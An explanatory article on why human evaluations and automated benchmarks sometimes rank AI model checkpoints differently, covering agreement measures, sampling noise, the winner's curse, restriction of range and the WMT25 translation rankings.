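# When human evaluation and automated benchmarks rank AI models differently

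## What a rank reversal is and how it is measured

A rank reversal occurs when two evaluations rank the same two AI models in opposite orders. Developers produce many versions of a model and usually release one. They choose it by ranking the versions on automatic scores, the reactions of ordinary users, and slow review by qualified people. Most reversals involve versions that nobody was going to release, but sometimes the two are the leading candidates, and the developer has to decide which evaluation to believe. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025, when it released an update of GPT-4o that automatic tests and trial users had favoured but some expert testers had found slightly off.

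### Where the candidates come from

Training changes a model's weights (the numbers inside it) in many small steps, and the developer periodically saves a copy, called a checkpoint. The developer can test or release any checkpoint as a model in its own right, and the last one may not be the best. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) studies this problem for robot controllers, where a falling training loss (the error on the training data) does not reliably point to the checkpoint that will complete the most tasks. Finding that checkpoint directly requires running every checkpoint many times on a real robot.

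Besides saving steps from a training run, developers produce candidates by varying the training data and settings. *DataDecide* (2025) compares models trained on 25 different collections of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. At one stage of training its 32-billion-parameter Think version, the team tried four learning rates (the size of each training step) in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. Developers can also vary the rewards in the later stage of reinforcement learning, where the model practises on tasks and a score steers the changes to its weights. When the Olmo team rewarded only following precise instructions, scores on a test of that skill rose while scores on a test of general chat fell. A mixture of rewards avoided the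 trade-off.

Merging adds still more candidates. A merged model is an average of the weights of several checkpoints, and making one takes almost no compute. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used a merge like this as the base checkpoint for further training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merges against the single checkpoint it had already picked, and kept the single checkpoint.

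Having experts evaluate dozens of candidates is impractical, so developers work in rounds, starting with fast automatic tests and running slower tests on the candidates that survive. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a small example involving a model that shortens the input to coding agents. The developers scored the last five checkpoints automatically, found that the scores were close, and then tried the survivors on real traffic. They released the checkpoint from step 2,000, the only one to pass all four real-workload tests, and warned that a reader going by the published scores would choose step 2,200 instead.

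The final choice of checkpoint often involves more judgment than the procedure suggests. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that no checkpoint satisfied the selection rule the team had written in advance. The team waived one failed item, and the first author then chose the release. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues carried forward two candidates, one with the best average score and one that had done better in an informal "vibe test".

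### The kinds of evaluation, from cheap to costly

Automatic evaluation means scoring without a person judging each output. The cheapest form is a benchmark with an answer key. A program either reads the probability that the model assigns to each listed option or lets the model write an answer and compares it with the key. For code, unit tests run the model's program and check whether it behaves as specified. Open Evals, the evaluation team at Hugging Face, rates such functional and rule-based checks as the best and rarest kind of metric.

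Translations and essays have no single right answer. Older translation metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that an output shares with a human reference translation. Trained metrics such as COMET are neural networks fitted to past human ratings, so they can give credit for a good paraphrase. However, *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is hard to trace why a trained metric gave the score it did. An LLM judge is a language model that follows written instructions to grade or compare the outputs of other models.

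Human evaluation methods include crowd votes, A/B tests and expert review. On public sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors see two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. In an A/B test, the developer gives different model versions to different live users and compares their reactions. Expert review is slower than either. In the translation evaluations that Kocmi and colleagues ran at Microsoft, paid bilingual annotators rated about 500 sentences per system on a scale from 0 to 100. They saw the source text but no reference translation. Every system translated the same sentences, and annotators who failed quality checks were removed.

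This order of cost is only rough, because a small expert panel can cost less than a thorough run of modern agent benchmarks, where models work through long tasks with tools. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* cites an estimate that such a run can cost more than $100,000.

Human evaluation is not always careful. A crowd voter may spend only a few seconds and have no way to check the answer, and users in an A/B test may simply click, come back or leave without judging anything. Careful evaluation means slow, costly judgement of outputs by qualified people, such as professional translators, the maintainers of a code base or expert testers. A reversal can therefore also arise between two human evaluations, one quick and one careful.

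### Reversals and level gaps

Evaluations can give the same models different scores and still rank them in the same order. Suppose an automatic test and two expert panels each score three models out of 100.

| Model | Automatic test | Strict panel | Lenient panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 51 | 78 |
| B | 76 | 44 | 79 |
| C | 71 | 40 | 70 |

The strict panel's scores are more than 30 points below the automatic ones. This is a level gap, which means that one evaluation gives all the models lower scores than another. The gap would matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether model A is good enough to release, but it doesn't affect the choice among the three models, because A is first, B second and C third in both columns. The lenient panel's scores are all within four points of the automatic ones, but they rank B ahead of A. This is a rank reversal, and it is also a top-choice reversal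 because the highest-ranked model differs between the two evaluations.

*X-Intelligence 3.0 Training and Evaluating Reasoning LLM for Semiconductor Display* (2025) reports two human evaluations that gave different scores but the same ranking. It compares DeepSeek-R1 with X-Intelligence, a model that the electronics company TCL built for engineers who make screens. Three experts with doctorates judged 400 answers from each model and found 69.5% of DeepSeek-R1's acceptable, against 82.8% of X-Intelligence's. Employees from various departments then judged 800 questions, including the first 400, and accepted 81.3% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 86.2% of X-Intelligence's. The employees may have been more lenient, or the added questions may have been easier. X-Intelligence stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from about 13 points to 5, so the order might have changed if the models had been closer.

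### Three measures of disagreement

Suppose each model $m$ in a set of $n$ models has an automatic score $a(m)$ and a careful score $h(m)$. The models form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Leaving ties aside, let $C$ be the number of pairs that both evaluations put in the same order and $D$ the number of reversed pairs.

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in the same order:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{C}{C+D}$$

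Kocmi and colleagues adopted this measure for translation metrics because people mostly use a metric to decide which of two systems is better. Kendall's tau, an older statistic, subtracts the reversed pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D} = 2 \times \text{agreement} - 1$$

Tau runs from 1 (identical orders) to −1 (opposite orders), and an order drawn at random gives 0 on average. The two measures carry the same information, as *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) notes for the version it calls decision accuracy. But an agreement of 80% sounds better than the equivalent tau of 0.6.

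Selection regret is the quality lost, on the evaluation taken as the standard, by releasing the model that the other evaluation picked:

$$\text{regret} = \max_m h(m) - h(\hat m), \qquad \hat m = \arg\max_m a(m)$$

The X-Intelligence paper reports enough numbers to work out all three. It compares seven versions of one model: the base, four fine-tuned on example answers (SFT), and two trained further on preferences between answers (RL). Each version answered 100 questions. The human score is a weighted average of six ratings from 0 to 3, with practicality weighted most heavily. For the automatic score, OpenAI's o4-mini model broke each answer and a reference answer into short statements. Precision is the share of the answer's statements that follow from the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's statements that the answer covers. The combined score is 0.3 times precision plus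 0.7 times recall.

| Model | Human score | Human rank | Combined automatic score | Automatic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.308 | 7 | 0.3663 | 7 |
| SFT 1 | 2.332 | 6 | 0.3840 | 5 |
| SFT 2 | 2.393 | 2 | 0.3971 | 2 |
| SFT 3 | 2.376 | 4 | 0.3842 | 4 |
| SFT 4 | 2.353 | 5 | 0.3683 | 6 |
| RL 1 | 2.386 | 3 | 0.3913 | 3 |
| RL 2 | 2.435 | 1 | 0.4001 | 1 |

Seven models make 21 pairs. Only SFT 1 and SFT 4 change places, so agreement is 20/21, or about 0.95, and tau is (20 − 1)/21 = 19/21, or about 0.90. RL 2 ranks first in both evaluations, so regret is zero.

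The result depends on how the developers combined precision and recall. Here is what happens if each stands alone:

| Automatic score | Reversed pairs | Agreement | Tau | Model picked | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 1 of 21 | 0.95 | 0.90 | RL 2 | 0 |
| Recall only | 4 of 21 | 0.81 | 0.62 | RL 1 | 0.049 |
| Precision only | 13 of 21 | 0.38 | −0.24 | SFT 3 | 0.059 |

Recall orders most pairs of models correctly, while precision orders fewer than half correctly. But a developer who released the top model on either metric would have lost nearly the same amount in human score. The loss is small on a scale of 0 to 3, but the seven human scores span only 0.127, so it is 39% of that range in one case and 46% in the other. A ranking can also get many pairs wrong and still identify the best model. In a separate test on four models, the developers used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and its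 ranking reversed three of the six pairs but still put the experts' favourite first. Its tau was zero, the average for a random ordering.

Agreement and tau can differ from regret because they count every pair of models equally, including pairs at the bottom of the list. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the usual way of testing model-selection methods. A developer deploys one model, so what matters is regret, or how far that model falls short of the best. The paper shows a case where the method with the better tau picks the worse model. Kim and colleagues report several measures side by side, which seems the safest practice. With held-out demonstrations in simulation, the ranking from their score had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ranking, but it put the best of 12 checkpoints first only 44% of the time. The normalised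 regret was still only 0.08 because the checkpoint it picked was usually almost as good as the best.

Regret also needs adjusting if the automatic score only shortlists models for the experts. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) defines a top-*k* version for choosing training data, which compares the best candidate overall with the best of the *k* candidates ranked highest by small training runs. For the seven X-Intelligence models, a shortlist of two would include the experts' top choice, RL 2, if it were based on recall, which ranks RL 2 second, but not if it were based on precision, which ranks it sixth.

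### What can lie behind a reversal

A reversal may be due to chance, because each evaluation uses a limited number of questions and, in human evaluations, a limited number of people. A second sample could restore the order. The human scores of SFT 1 and SFT 4 differ by 0.021 on 100 questions, and the developers give no margin of error, so their reversal may well be chance. Training also adds noise. Heineman and colleagues found that small models' accuracy on one science benchmark varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 training checkpoints. Human preferences can be just as unstable. In *PAN 2* (2026), a paper on a model that simulates environments, reviewers compared the released merged model with two alternatives. It scored 18 and 28 rating points higher, but both leads were within the margin of error, and the order changed when the analysis included only matched reviewers and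 cases.

The automatic score may instead measure the wrong thing or leave something out. Kim and colleagues give a hypothetical example with two robot controllers. One copies a human demonstration almost perfectly except for a single movement, which breaks the cup. The other strays slightly throughout but delivers the cup intact. The first has the lower average error. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the fault is in the averaging. Answer keys can also be wrong. Lambert cites a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, that asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth. The official answer is oganesson, which is synthetic and probably a solid.

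The human judgement can also be at fault. Raters may lack the knowledge to spot an error, work too fast, or reward a pleasant style. The evaluation called "the standard" in the formula for regret can itself be wrong, and the counts alone cannot show which evaluation erred. Kocmi and colleagues examined the 1,176 pairs of translation systems that their annotators had separated most clearly, and the best metric, COMET, still disagreed with the annotators on just under 1% of them. They allowed for two explanations, that the metrics cannot fully replace human evaluation or that the annotators had misjudged those systems.

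## How often reversals occur, and how many are chance

Chance alone can make two evaluations rank a pair of models in opposite orders, even if both measure the same quality and neither is biased. So before interpreting a reversal, it helps to know how often chance would produce one.

### How chance reverses a pair

The usual measure of luck is the standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the value that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for language models. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, its score has a standard error of

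$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the difference between two models that answer separate sets of questions has a standard error of

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

Suppose checkpoint A would get 62% of all possible questions right and checkpoint B 60%, and each is tested on a separate random sample of 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The true gap of 2 points is only 0.65 standard errors, so if the measured difference is normally distributed, B would outscore A in about 26% of repetitions.

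Now suppose that human raters compare the two checkpoints' answers, and that in the long run they prefer A's answer 55% of the time. With 100 comparisons the standard error is 5 points, about the same size as A's true lead. B comes out ahead about 16% of the time, if half the ties count for each side. Here are the four possible outcomes, assuming that the errors of the two evaluations are independent:

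| | Raters put A first | Raters put B first |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark puts A first | 62% | 12% |
| Benchmark puts B first | 22% | 4% |

The evaluations disagree in about a third of repetitions. These reversals are due to chance, since in this example raters don't notice any quality that the benchmark misses, but a developer who saw one might start looking for such a quality. The raters are right in about 65% of the disagreements, though only because their 100 comparisons happen to be less noisy than the benchmark's 500 questions, relative to the gap each is measuring.

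Larger samples reduce disagreement slowly. The developer would need about 3,200 questions per checkpoint and about 270 human comparisons to bring each evaluation's error rate down to 5%. Even then, the two evaluations would disagree almost one time in ten.

### Using the same questions for both models

Developers rarely give two checkpoints separate questions, and this works in their favour. If both checkpoints answer the same 500 questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and leaves the difference roughly alone. The formula for this paired comparison subtracts the error that the two models share:

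$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is about equal to the variance of one model's score, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.5. In the example above, pairing would then cut the standard error from 3.1 points to 2.2 and the benchmark's error rate from 26% to 18%. Disagreement with the raters would fall only from 33% to 28%, because pairing does not change the raters' error.

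Some of the remaining noise comes from the model itself, which may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang found that in paired comparisons this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. A developer can reduce the model's noise by running each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of a typical difference is 6 points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with both pairing and averaging. The smallest difference that passes the usual significance test falls from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

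One of Wang's examples is close to the choice developers face. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and one scored higher throughout on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. When Wang resampled the tasks separately for each run, the order often flipped. Resampling the same tasks for both runs put the lead at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's score over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. That is strong evidence that the higher-scoring run is better, but it doesn't show which of the five checkpoints to release.

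The simple formula can also make a score look more precise than it is. It assumes that the questions are independent, but reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests repeat one question in many languages. When Miller accounted for these related questions in results for Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP, a reading test, rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

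Benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved are a particular problem. *Balance of Benchmarks* (November 2026) compared closely ranked recent models, including pairs in which both got at least 171 of 180 questions right and differed by one answer. At 95% accuracy on 180 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, even under Wang's rule for paired comparisons. One answer is worth 0.56 points, so the order of such a pair is almost no evidence of which model is better.

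### Why the winner's score is too high

The calculation so far has involved two checkpoints, but a developer may have dozens, and choosing the one with the highest score favors checkpoints whose scores were raised by chance. If a developer tests ten checkpoints that would all score exactly 60% in the long run on the same 500 questions, with a $\rho$ of 0.5, the highest score will be about 62.4% on average. With a hundred such checkpoints, it will be about 63.9%. A human evaluation of the ten would rank the same checkpoint first only one time in ten, since they are all equally good.

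Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 public benchmarks. They ranked all the models on a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, smaller than the full set, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They averaged this excess over thousands of samples and scaled it to the full number of tasks. The top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than one point on seven benchmarks.

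On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated excess. Each leader kept first place in only about 30% of the resamples, and the third-place model took it in 26%. By the same analysis, 13 models belong to a leading group whose order the tasks can't settle.

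They also checked the correction by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. On average across benchmarks, the top model's score was off by 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it. The problem comes from selecting the model with the highest score, so it would also occur on a private benchmark whose questions no model had seen.

Small test sets make the effect much worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied programs that write many candidate instructions for a language model and keep the one with the best validation score. When one such program, MIPROv2, used only 16 validation questions, the winning instruction's validation score was 5.5 points too high on one task and 6.6 on another. Larger validation sets cut the excess to 0.7 and 2.4 points. With 16 questions, six to nine candidates tied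 for the best score, and the program kept the first.

The automatic winner's lead will usually shrink, and sometimes vanish, in the human evaluation a developer runs next, even if the automatic score measures exactly what the raters care about. The raters begin with a fresh sample, so the winner loses whatever part of its lead was luck.

### What studies have found across many models

Most published comparisons cover models of very different ability, and on these models human evaluations and benchmarks usually agree well. For example, *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 benchmarks with a large human study. More than 2,000 paid annotators compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 on over 11,000 single questions and 2,000 longer conversations. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings,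 but there was little correlation on open question answering and help with language. On safety and on two kinds of adversarial prompt, which tested for dishonest and harmful answers, models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower human ratings.

The human study was large but covered only four models, all from Meta's Llama 2 Chat family, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Four models make six pairs, and a random ordering has a one in six chance of getting at least five right. The paper also reports that three underlying dimensions account for the whole pattern of correlations, but scores from four models can never produce more than three. The largest model is ten times the size of the smallest, so a benchmark could do well here just by separating large models from small ones.

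The safety result is more interesting because it has plausible explanations other than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety benchmarks are poor. If the first explanation is right, a developer who chose among these models by general benchmarks would tend to pick one that raters found less safe. But this result also comes from just four models in one family.

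*PersistBench* is a more recent case of agreement. It tests whether chat assistants misuse what they remember about a user by bringing up irrelevant memories or agreeing with the user's stored beliefs when the question calls for a neutral answer. An LLM judge grades the answers. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark's ranking of eight models against 150 ratings from six people. The models' human ratings and automatic failure rates correlated at −0.90 for irrelevant memories and −0.88 for undue agreement. The correlations are negative because a good model has a high rating and a low failure rate. GPT-5.2 came first in both evaluations on both problems.

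The agreement is real, but the task was fairly easy because the models differed so much. Across all 18 models in the benchmark, the failure rate for irrelevant memories ran from 4% to 91%. Eight models make 28 pairs, so 150 ratings come to about five per pair. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.90 across eight models is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.98. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that there are too few ratings to estimate the gaps between models.

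*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, reports even closer agreement, and across more models. Human graders and GPT-5.6 Sol, used as an LLM judge, put 132 of 136 pairs of models in the same order, and no model moved by more than two places. The humans gave higher scores on average, 39.7% compared with the judge's 33.4%. The two agreed much less on single answers, where their scores differed by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 2 in about a fifth of cases, but most of these differences averaged out over 222 questions.

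The results of other studies are less clear. *Before the Action* (2026) compared an LLM judge with 1,500 expert judgements of 16 models in three fields. The judge and the experts ranked the same top three in the same order in finance and biomedicine, and in social science they disagreed on the order of third and fourth. But lower in the biomedical ranking, they placed one model nine places apart and another seven. *Verify with Caution* (2025) examined automatic checks of whether a text is faithful to its sources. On eight collections with six systems each, GPT-4-turbo put an average of 26% of pairs of systems in the wrong order, and a smaller specialised model 20%. Most of those pairs were too close to separate statistically, so an unknown but probably large part of the error is chance.

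A crude metric can fail even when the experts see clear differences. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts scored five current models on business decisions, and the researchers also computed BLEU, the word-overlap metric, for 32 of the questions:

| Model | Expert score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.15 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.78 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.68 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.57 | 3.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.30 | 3.5 |

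BLEU reverses only two of the ten pairs, but it ties three others, and both reversals involve Opus 4.8, the model it ranks first. A developer who released Opus 4.8 because of this ranking would have a selection regret of 0.47, more than half the gap between the models the experts rated best and worst. With only 32 questions, some of this may be chance, but counting shared words is a poor way to judge business advice anyway.

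### What happens when the candidates are close

Developers mostly need evaluations to choose among versions of one model. This is harder than the task in these studies, because the versions tend to be much closer in performance than the entries on a public leaderboard.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested how well LLM judges rank 18 models, using the votes on Chatbot Arena as the standard. The results varied greatly with the judge. On one set of questions, the rank correlation with the Arena was 0.91 with GPT-4-turbo as the judge and −0.13 with a small Llama 2 model. In the best arrangement they report, GPT-4o scored each answer to the questions in a benchmark called Arena-Hard. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.87 with the Arena's, so about 10 of the 153 pairs of models were in the opposite order from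 the Arena's.

They then repeated the comparison using only pairs of models with similar Arena ratings. Agreement fell sharply for almost every judge and method. In one case with GPT-4o as the judge, tau dropped by 0.25 for pairs within about 40 rating points, so roughly 12 more pairs in every hundred were in the wrong order. A 40-point gap means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time, which is close to the 55% in the worked example.

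Noise in the votes can explain few of the extra reversals, because Gao and colleagues removed every pair of models whose Arena confidence intervals overlapped. They did not do the same for the automatic scores, so some of the extra reversals may still come from sampling error in those scores.

In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion by examining pairs of models with nearly the same automatic score. According to the paper, more than 90% of recent papers on training models from preferences report results only on AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The typical improvement in these papers is about two points, so Xu, Gaur and colleagues recalculated the agreement with Chatbot Arena for pairs less than two points apart, or less than half a point apart on MT-Bench, where improvements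 are smaller. The last column converts their tau into a share of pairs, ignoring ties.

| Automatic evaluation | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs | Close pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.87 | 0.20 | 40% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 34% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 | 40% |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.38 | 31% |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.08 | 46% |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 | 33% |

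For pairs this close, the evaluations get between 31% and 46% in the wrong order, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Many of these reversals are probably due to chance. If each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts counts as a win or a loss, a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points, and by Wang's rule the paired difference has about the same standard error. A gap of less than two points is therefore barely more than one standard error at most, so a new set of prompts would often reverse the pair even if no humans were involved.

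Neither study therefore shows how many close reversals would remain if both evaluations were much larger. Both studies also use crowd votes, not careful evaluation, as the standard. They do establish that a high correlation over a whole leaderboard is no evidence that an automatic score can be used to choose between two good candidates.

### Why a high correlation allows many reversals

Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves room for many reversals. If automatic and human scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the expected share of reversed pairs is

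$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

At $r = 0.9$, about 14% of model pairs, or one in seven, are reversed. Most of those pairs have close scores, and a ranking of very different models has relatively few pairs that close.

Now suppose the developer keeps only candidates whose human scores have a fraction $u$ of the original spread. The automatic score is as accurate as before for each model, in the sense that it strays from the human score by the same typical amount. But the real differences are smaller, so the same error covers more of them, and the correlation falls to

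$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

Here is the effect when the original correlation is 0.9:

| Spread of the candidates | Correlation | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.90 | 14% |
| Half the original spread | 0.72 | 24% |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 35% |
| An eighth | 0.25 | 42% |

Statisticians call this restriction of range. The same benchmark can agree closely with human rankings across a leaderboard and still reverse more than a third of the pairs on a shortlist. This often happens at the top of a ranking, because the best models tend to have similar scores, but in *Before the Action* the large shifts were among the weaker models.

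The error in this calculation includes both sampling noise and any quality that raters notice but the automatic score leaves out. A larger test would reduce only the sampling noise, so some reversals among close candidates would remain however many questions the developer added.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected the scores of 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying factors explain over 90% of the variation. Much of what a benchmark measures across such a collection is therefore general ability. Human ratings probably reflect general ability too, which may explain why they correlate so highly with benchmark scores. But two late checkpoints of the same model may hardly differ in general ability, so the choice between them depends on narrower qualities, and a leaderboard correlation provides very little information about those.

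### How large a lead has to be

In *ReFigBench* (2026), which asks models to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, the automatic judge agreed with people more often when its scores for two slides were further apart. It agreed with 72% of the decisive human choices overall, more often than two annotators agreed with each other. Agreement was about 50% when the scores were less than two points apart and 87% when they were more than ten points apart. The paper therefore treats automatic margins below two points as ties.

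The machine translation competition WMT has data for whole systems. In the 2024 round, WMT24, professional translators marked the errors in each system's output, and the organisers tested which pairs of systems differed significantly in these human scores. They then fitted a curve showing how the chance of a significant difference in human scores rises with the difference in an automatic metric. They also calculated how large a metric difference must be to be likely to be statistically significant in the metric's own scores. The table gives the differences needed for 80% confidence in each case.

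| Languages | BLEU, significant by the metric itself | BLEU, significant to translators | COMET, significant by the metric itself | COMET, significant to translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.97 | 5.4 | 0.0043 | 0.018 |
| English to Spanish | 0.93 | 11 | 0.0055 | 0.017 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 0.89 | 1.4 | 0.0046 | 0.021 |

Translation researchers have commonly assumed that people notice an improvement of 2 BLEU points. The estimated threshold is more than 4 points for German and more than 10 for Spanish. The threshold for COMET, a trained metric, varies much less across languages. For both metrics, a wide range of score differences are statistically significant but don't reliably predict a difference in human judgments, especially in German and Spanish. Running the metrics on more test sentences would not eliminate this range.

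These thresholds are rough. When the organisers left out one system at a time and checked the predictions, the precision of the Spanish BLEU threshold ranged from 0% to 100%, so the figure of 11 deserves little weight. The thresholds also depend on how much text the translators rated, since a larger sample would make smaller differences significant. And they set a stricter standard than getting the order right. Tom Kocmi and co-authors, also in 2024, found that a gap of 2.34 BLEU points or 0.0056 on COMET is enough for the metric and humans to agree on the better system 80% of the time.

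An individual reversal is hard to dismiss as chance if each evaluation on its own separates the two models by at least two standard errors, in opposite directions. Many published comparisons don't give the figures needed to check this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes how the errors in the two kinds of evaluation differ. If human judgement is the standard, a human-only comparison is noisy but unbiased, so its error shrinks as ratings accumulate. A metric-only comparison generally also has a bias, which stays the same however many outputs the developer scores.

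### Why there is no overall rate

The share of reversed pairs in these studies ranges from 3% in *The LALA Benchmark* to more than 40% for close pairs in *The Progress Illusion*. Averaging these figures would be a mistake because much of the variation comes from which models the researchers compared. The same evaluation would have given a different share with a different set of models.

The published cases are also a selective sample. Researchers who build an automatic evaluation check it against human judgement to show that it works, and evaluations that fail the check are less likely to be published. All the automatic evaluations that Xu, Gaur and colleagues analysed had reported a tau above 0.8 with human rankings. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because a striking reversal is more interesting to write about than a release where every evaluation picked the same checkpoint.

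Many of the checks are also small. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve benchmarks for systems that write research reports, all checked against human experts. Six of the checks used the experts' overall preferences and compared three to seven systems each. Three systems make three pairs, so one reversal changes the agreement by 33 percentage points.

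The most relevant comparisons take place inside companies. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that the scores in a release announcement are a small fraction of the evaluations run during development, many of which compare checkpoints. Outsiders see the released model's scores but almost never those of the versions it beat. Even the public record is incomplete. Before filtering, their collection of public scores covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks but contained only 7.6% of the possible scores, in a mixture of developers' own figures and outside tests under different settings.

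Translation comes closest to having a usable reversal rate. WMT publishes automatic and human rankings of the same systems, so outsiders can count how often the two put different systems first, as at WMT25. But WMT's entries come from many teams and may differ much more than the last few checkpoints of one training run. To estimate how often reversals affect a release, several developers would have to publish both rankings for all their final candidates, even when the two agree.

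## Models trained to score well on the metric

Developers can use an automatic metric in training as well as in testing, by rewarding a model for high-scoring outputs. The model then improves partly by producing better outputs and partly by learning whatever the metric rewards by mistake. The 2025 round of the WMT translation competition (WMT25) gives an unusually full picture of how this may affect a ranking, because its organisers ranked the same systems twice. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gave an automatic ranking in August. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported the results from human annotators in November.

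Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Tencent's Hunyuan, ranked first in the automatic evaluation for 15 of the 16 language pairs that went on to human evaluation, but the annotators ranked it first in only one. They most often favoured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the top group in 14 pairs, excluding the human translations that the organisers had also entered.

### How AutoRank works

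The competition had 60 systems, but the budget for annotators covered only about 18 per language pair, so the organisers chose which to evaluate using a combined automatic score, AutoRank. For most language pairs, AutoRank combines five scores. Two come from GEMBA-ESA, an LLM judge that grades translations out of 100 without a reference, run once with GPT-4.1 and once with Cohere's Command A. The other three come from trained metrics. MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and XCOMET-XL compare the translation with a reference, while CometKiwi-XL uses only the source text and the translation.

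A system's score $x$ on each metric is its average over the paragraphs of the test set. The metrics use different scales, so the organisers convert each score to

$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{Q_{100} - Q_{25}}$$

where the median is taken over all systems, $Q_{100}$ is the best score and $Q_{25}$ is the score that a quarter of the systems fall below. The purpose is to stop one terrible system from hiding the differences among the good ones. Suppose five systems score 90, 88, 86, 84 and 10 on some metric. Ordinary rescaling from worst to best would squeeze the first four into the top 8% of the scale, and the metric would then have almost no influence on their order when averaged with the others. With the formula above, the median is 86 and the denominator is 90 − 84 = 6, so the first four get 0.67, 0.33, 0 and −0.33. The last gets about −12.7.

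The organisers then average each system's $z$ values with equal weights and map the averages onto a scale from 1 for the best system to $N$ for the worst of $N$ systems:

$$\text{AutoRank} = 1 + (N-1)\,\frac{\bar z_{\max} - \bar z}{\bar z_{\max} - \bar z_{\min}}$$

Despite its name, AutoRank is a score, not a position. Gemini placed second for English to Czech with a score of 3.4 and eighth for English to Egyptian Arabic with 5.8. The worst system in each language pair sets one end of the scale, so scores from different pairs aren't comparable.

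AutoRank uses only chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai, where the reliability of the trained metrics is unknown. The chrF++ metric counts the character and word sequences that a translation shares with the reference.

### How the annotators scored the translations

In 14 language pairs, the annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA). They marked each error in a paragraph as minor or major and then gave the paragraph a score from 0 to 100. The guidance for the scale defined 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect" (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Marking the errors first should make the scores more consistent, because the annotator has just looked at what is wrong. Each translation received two such annotations.

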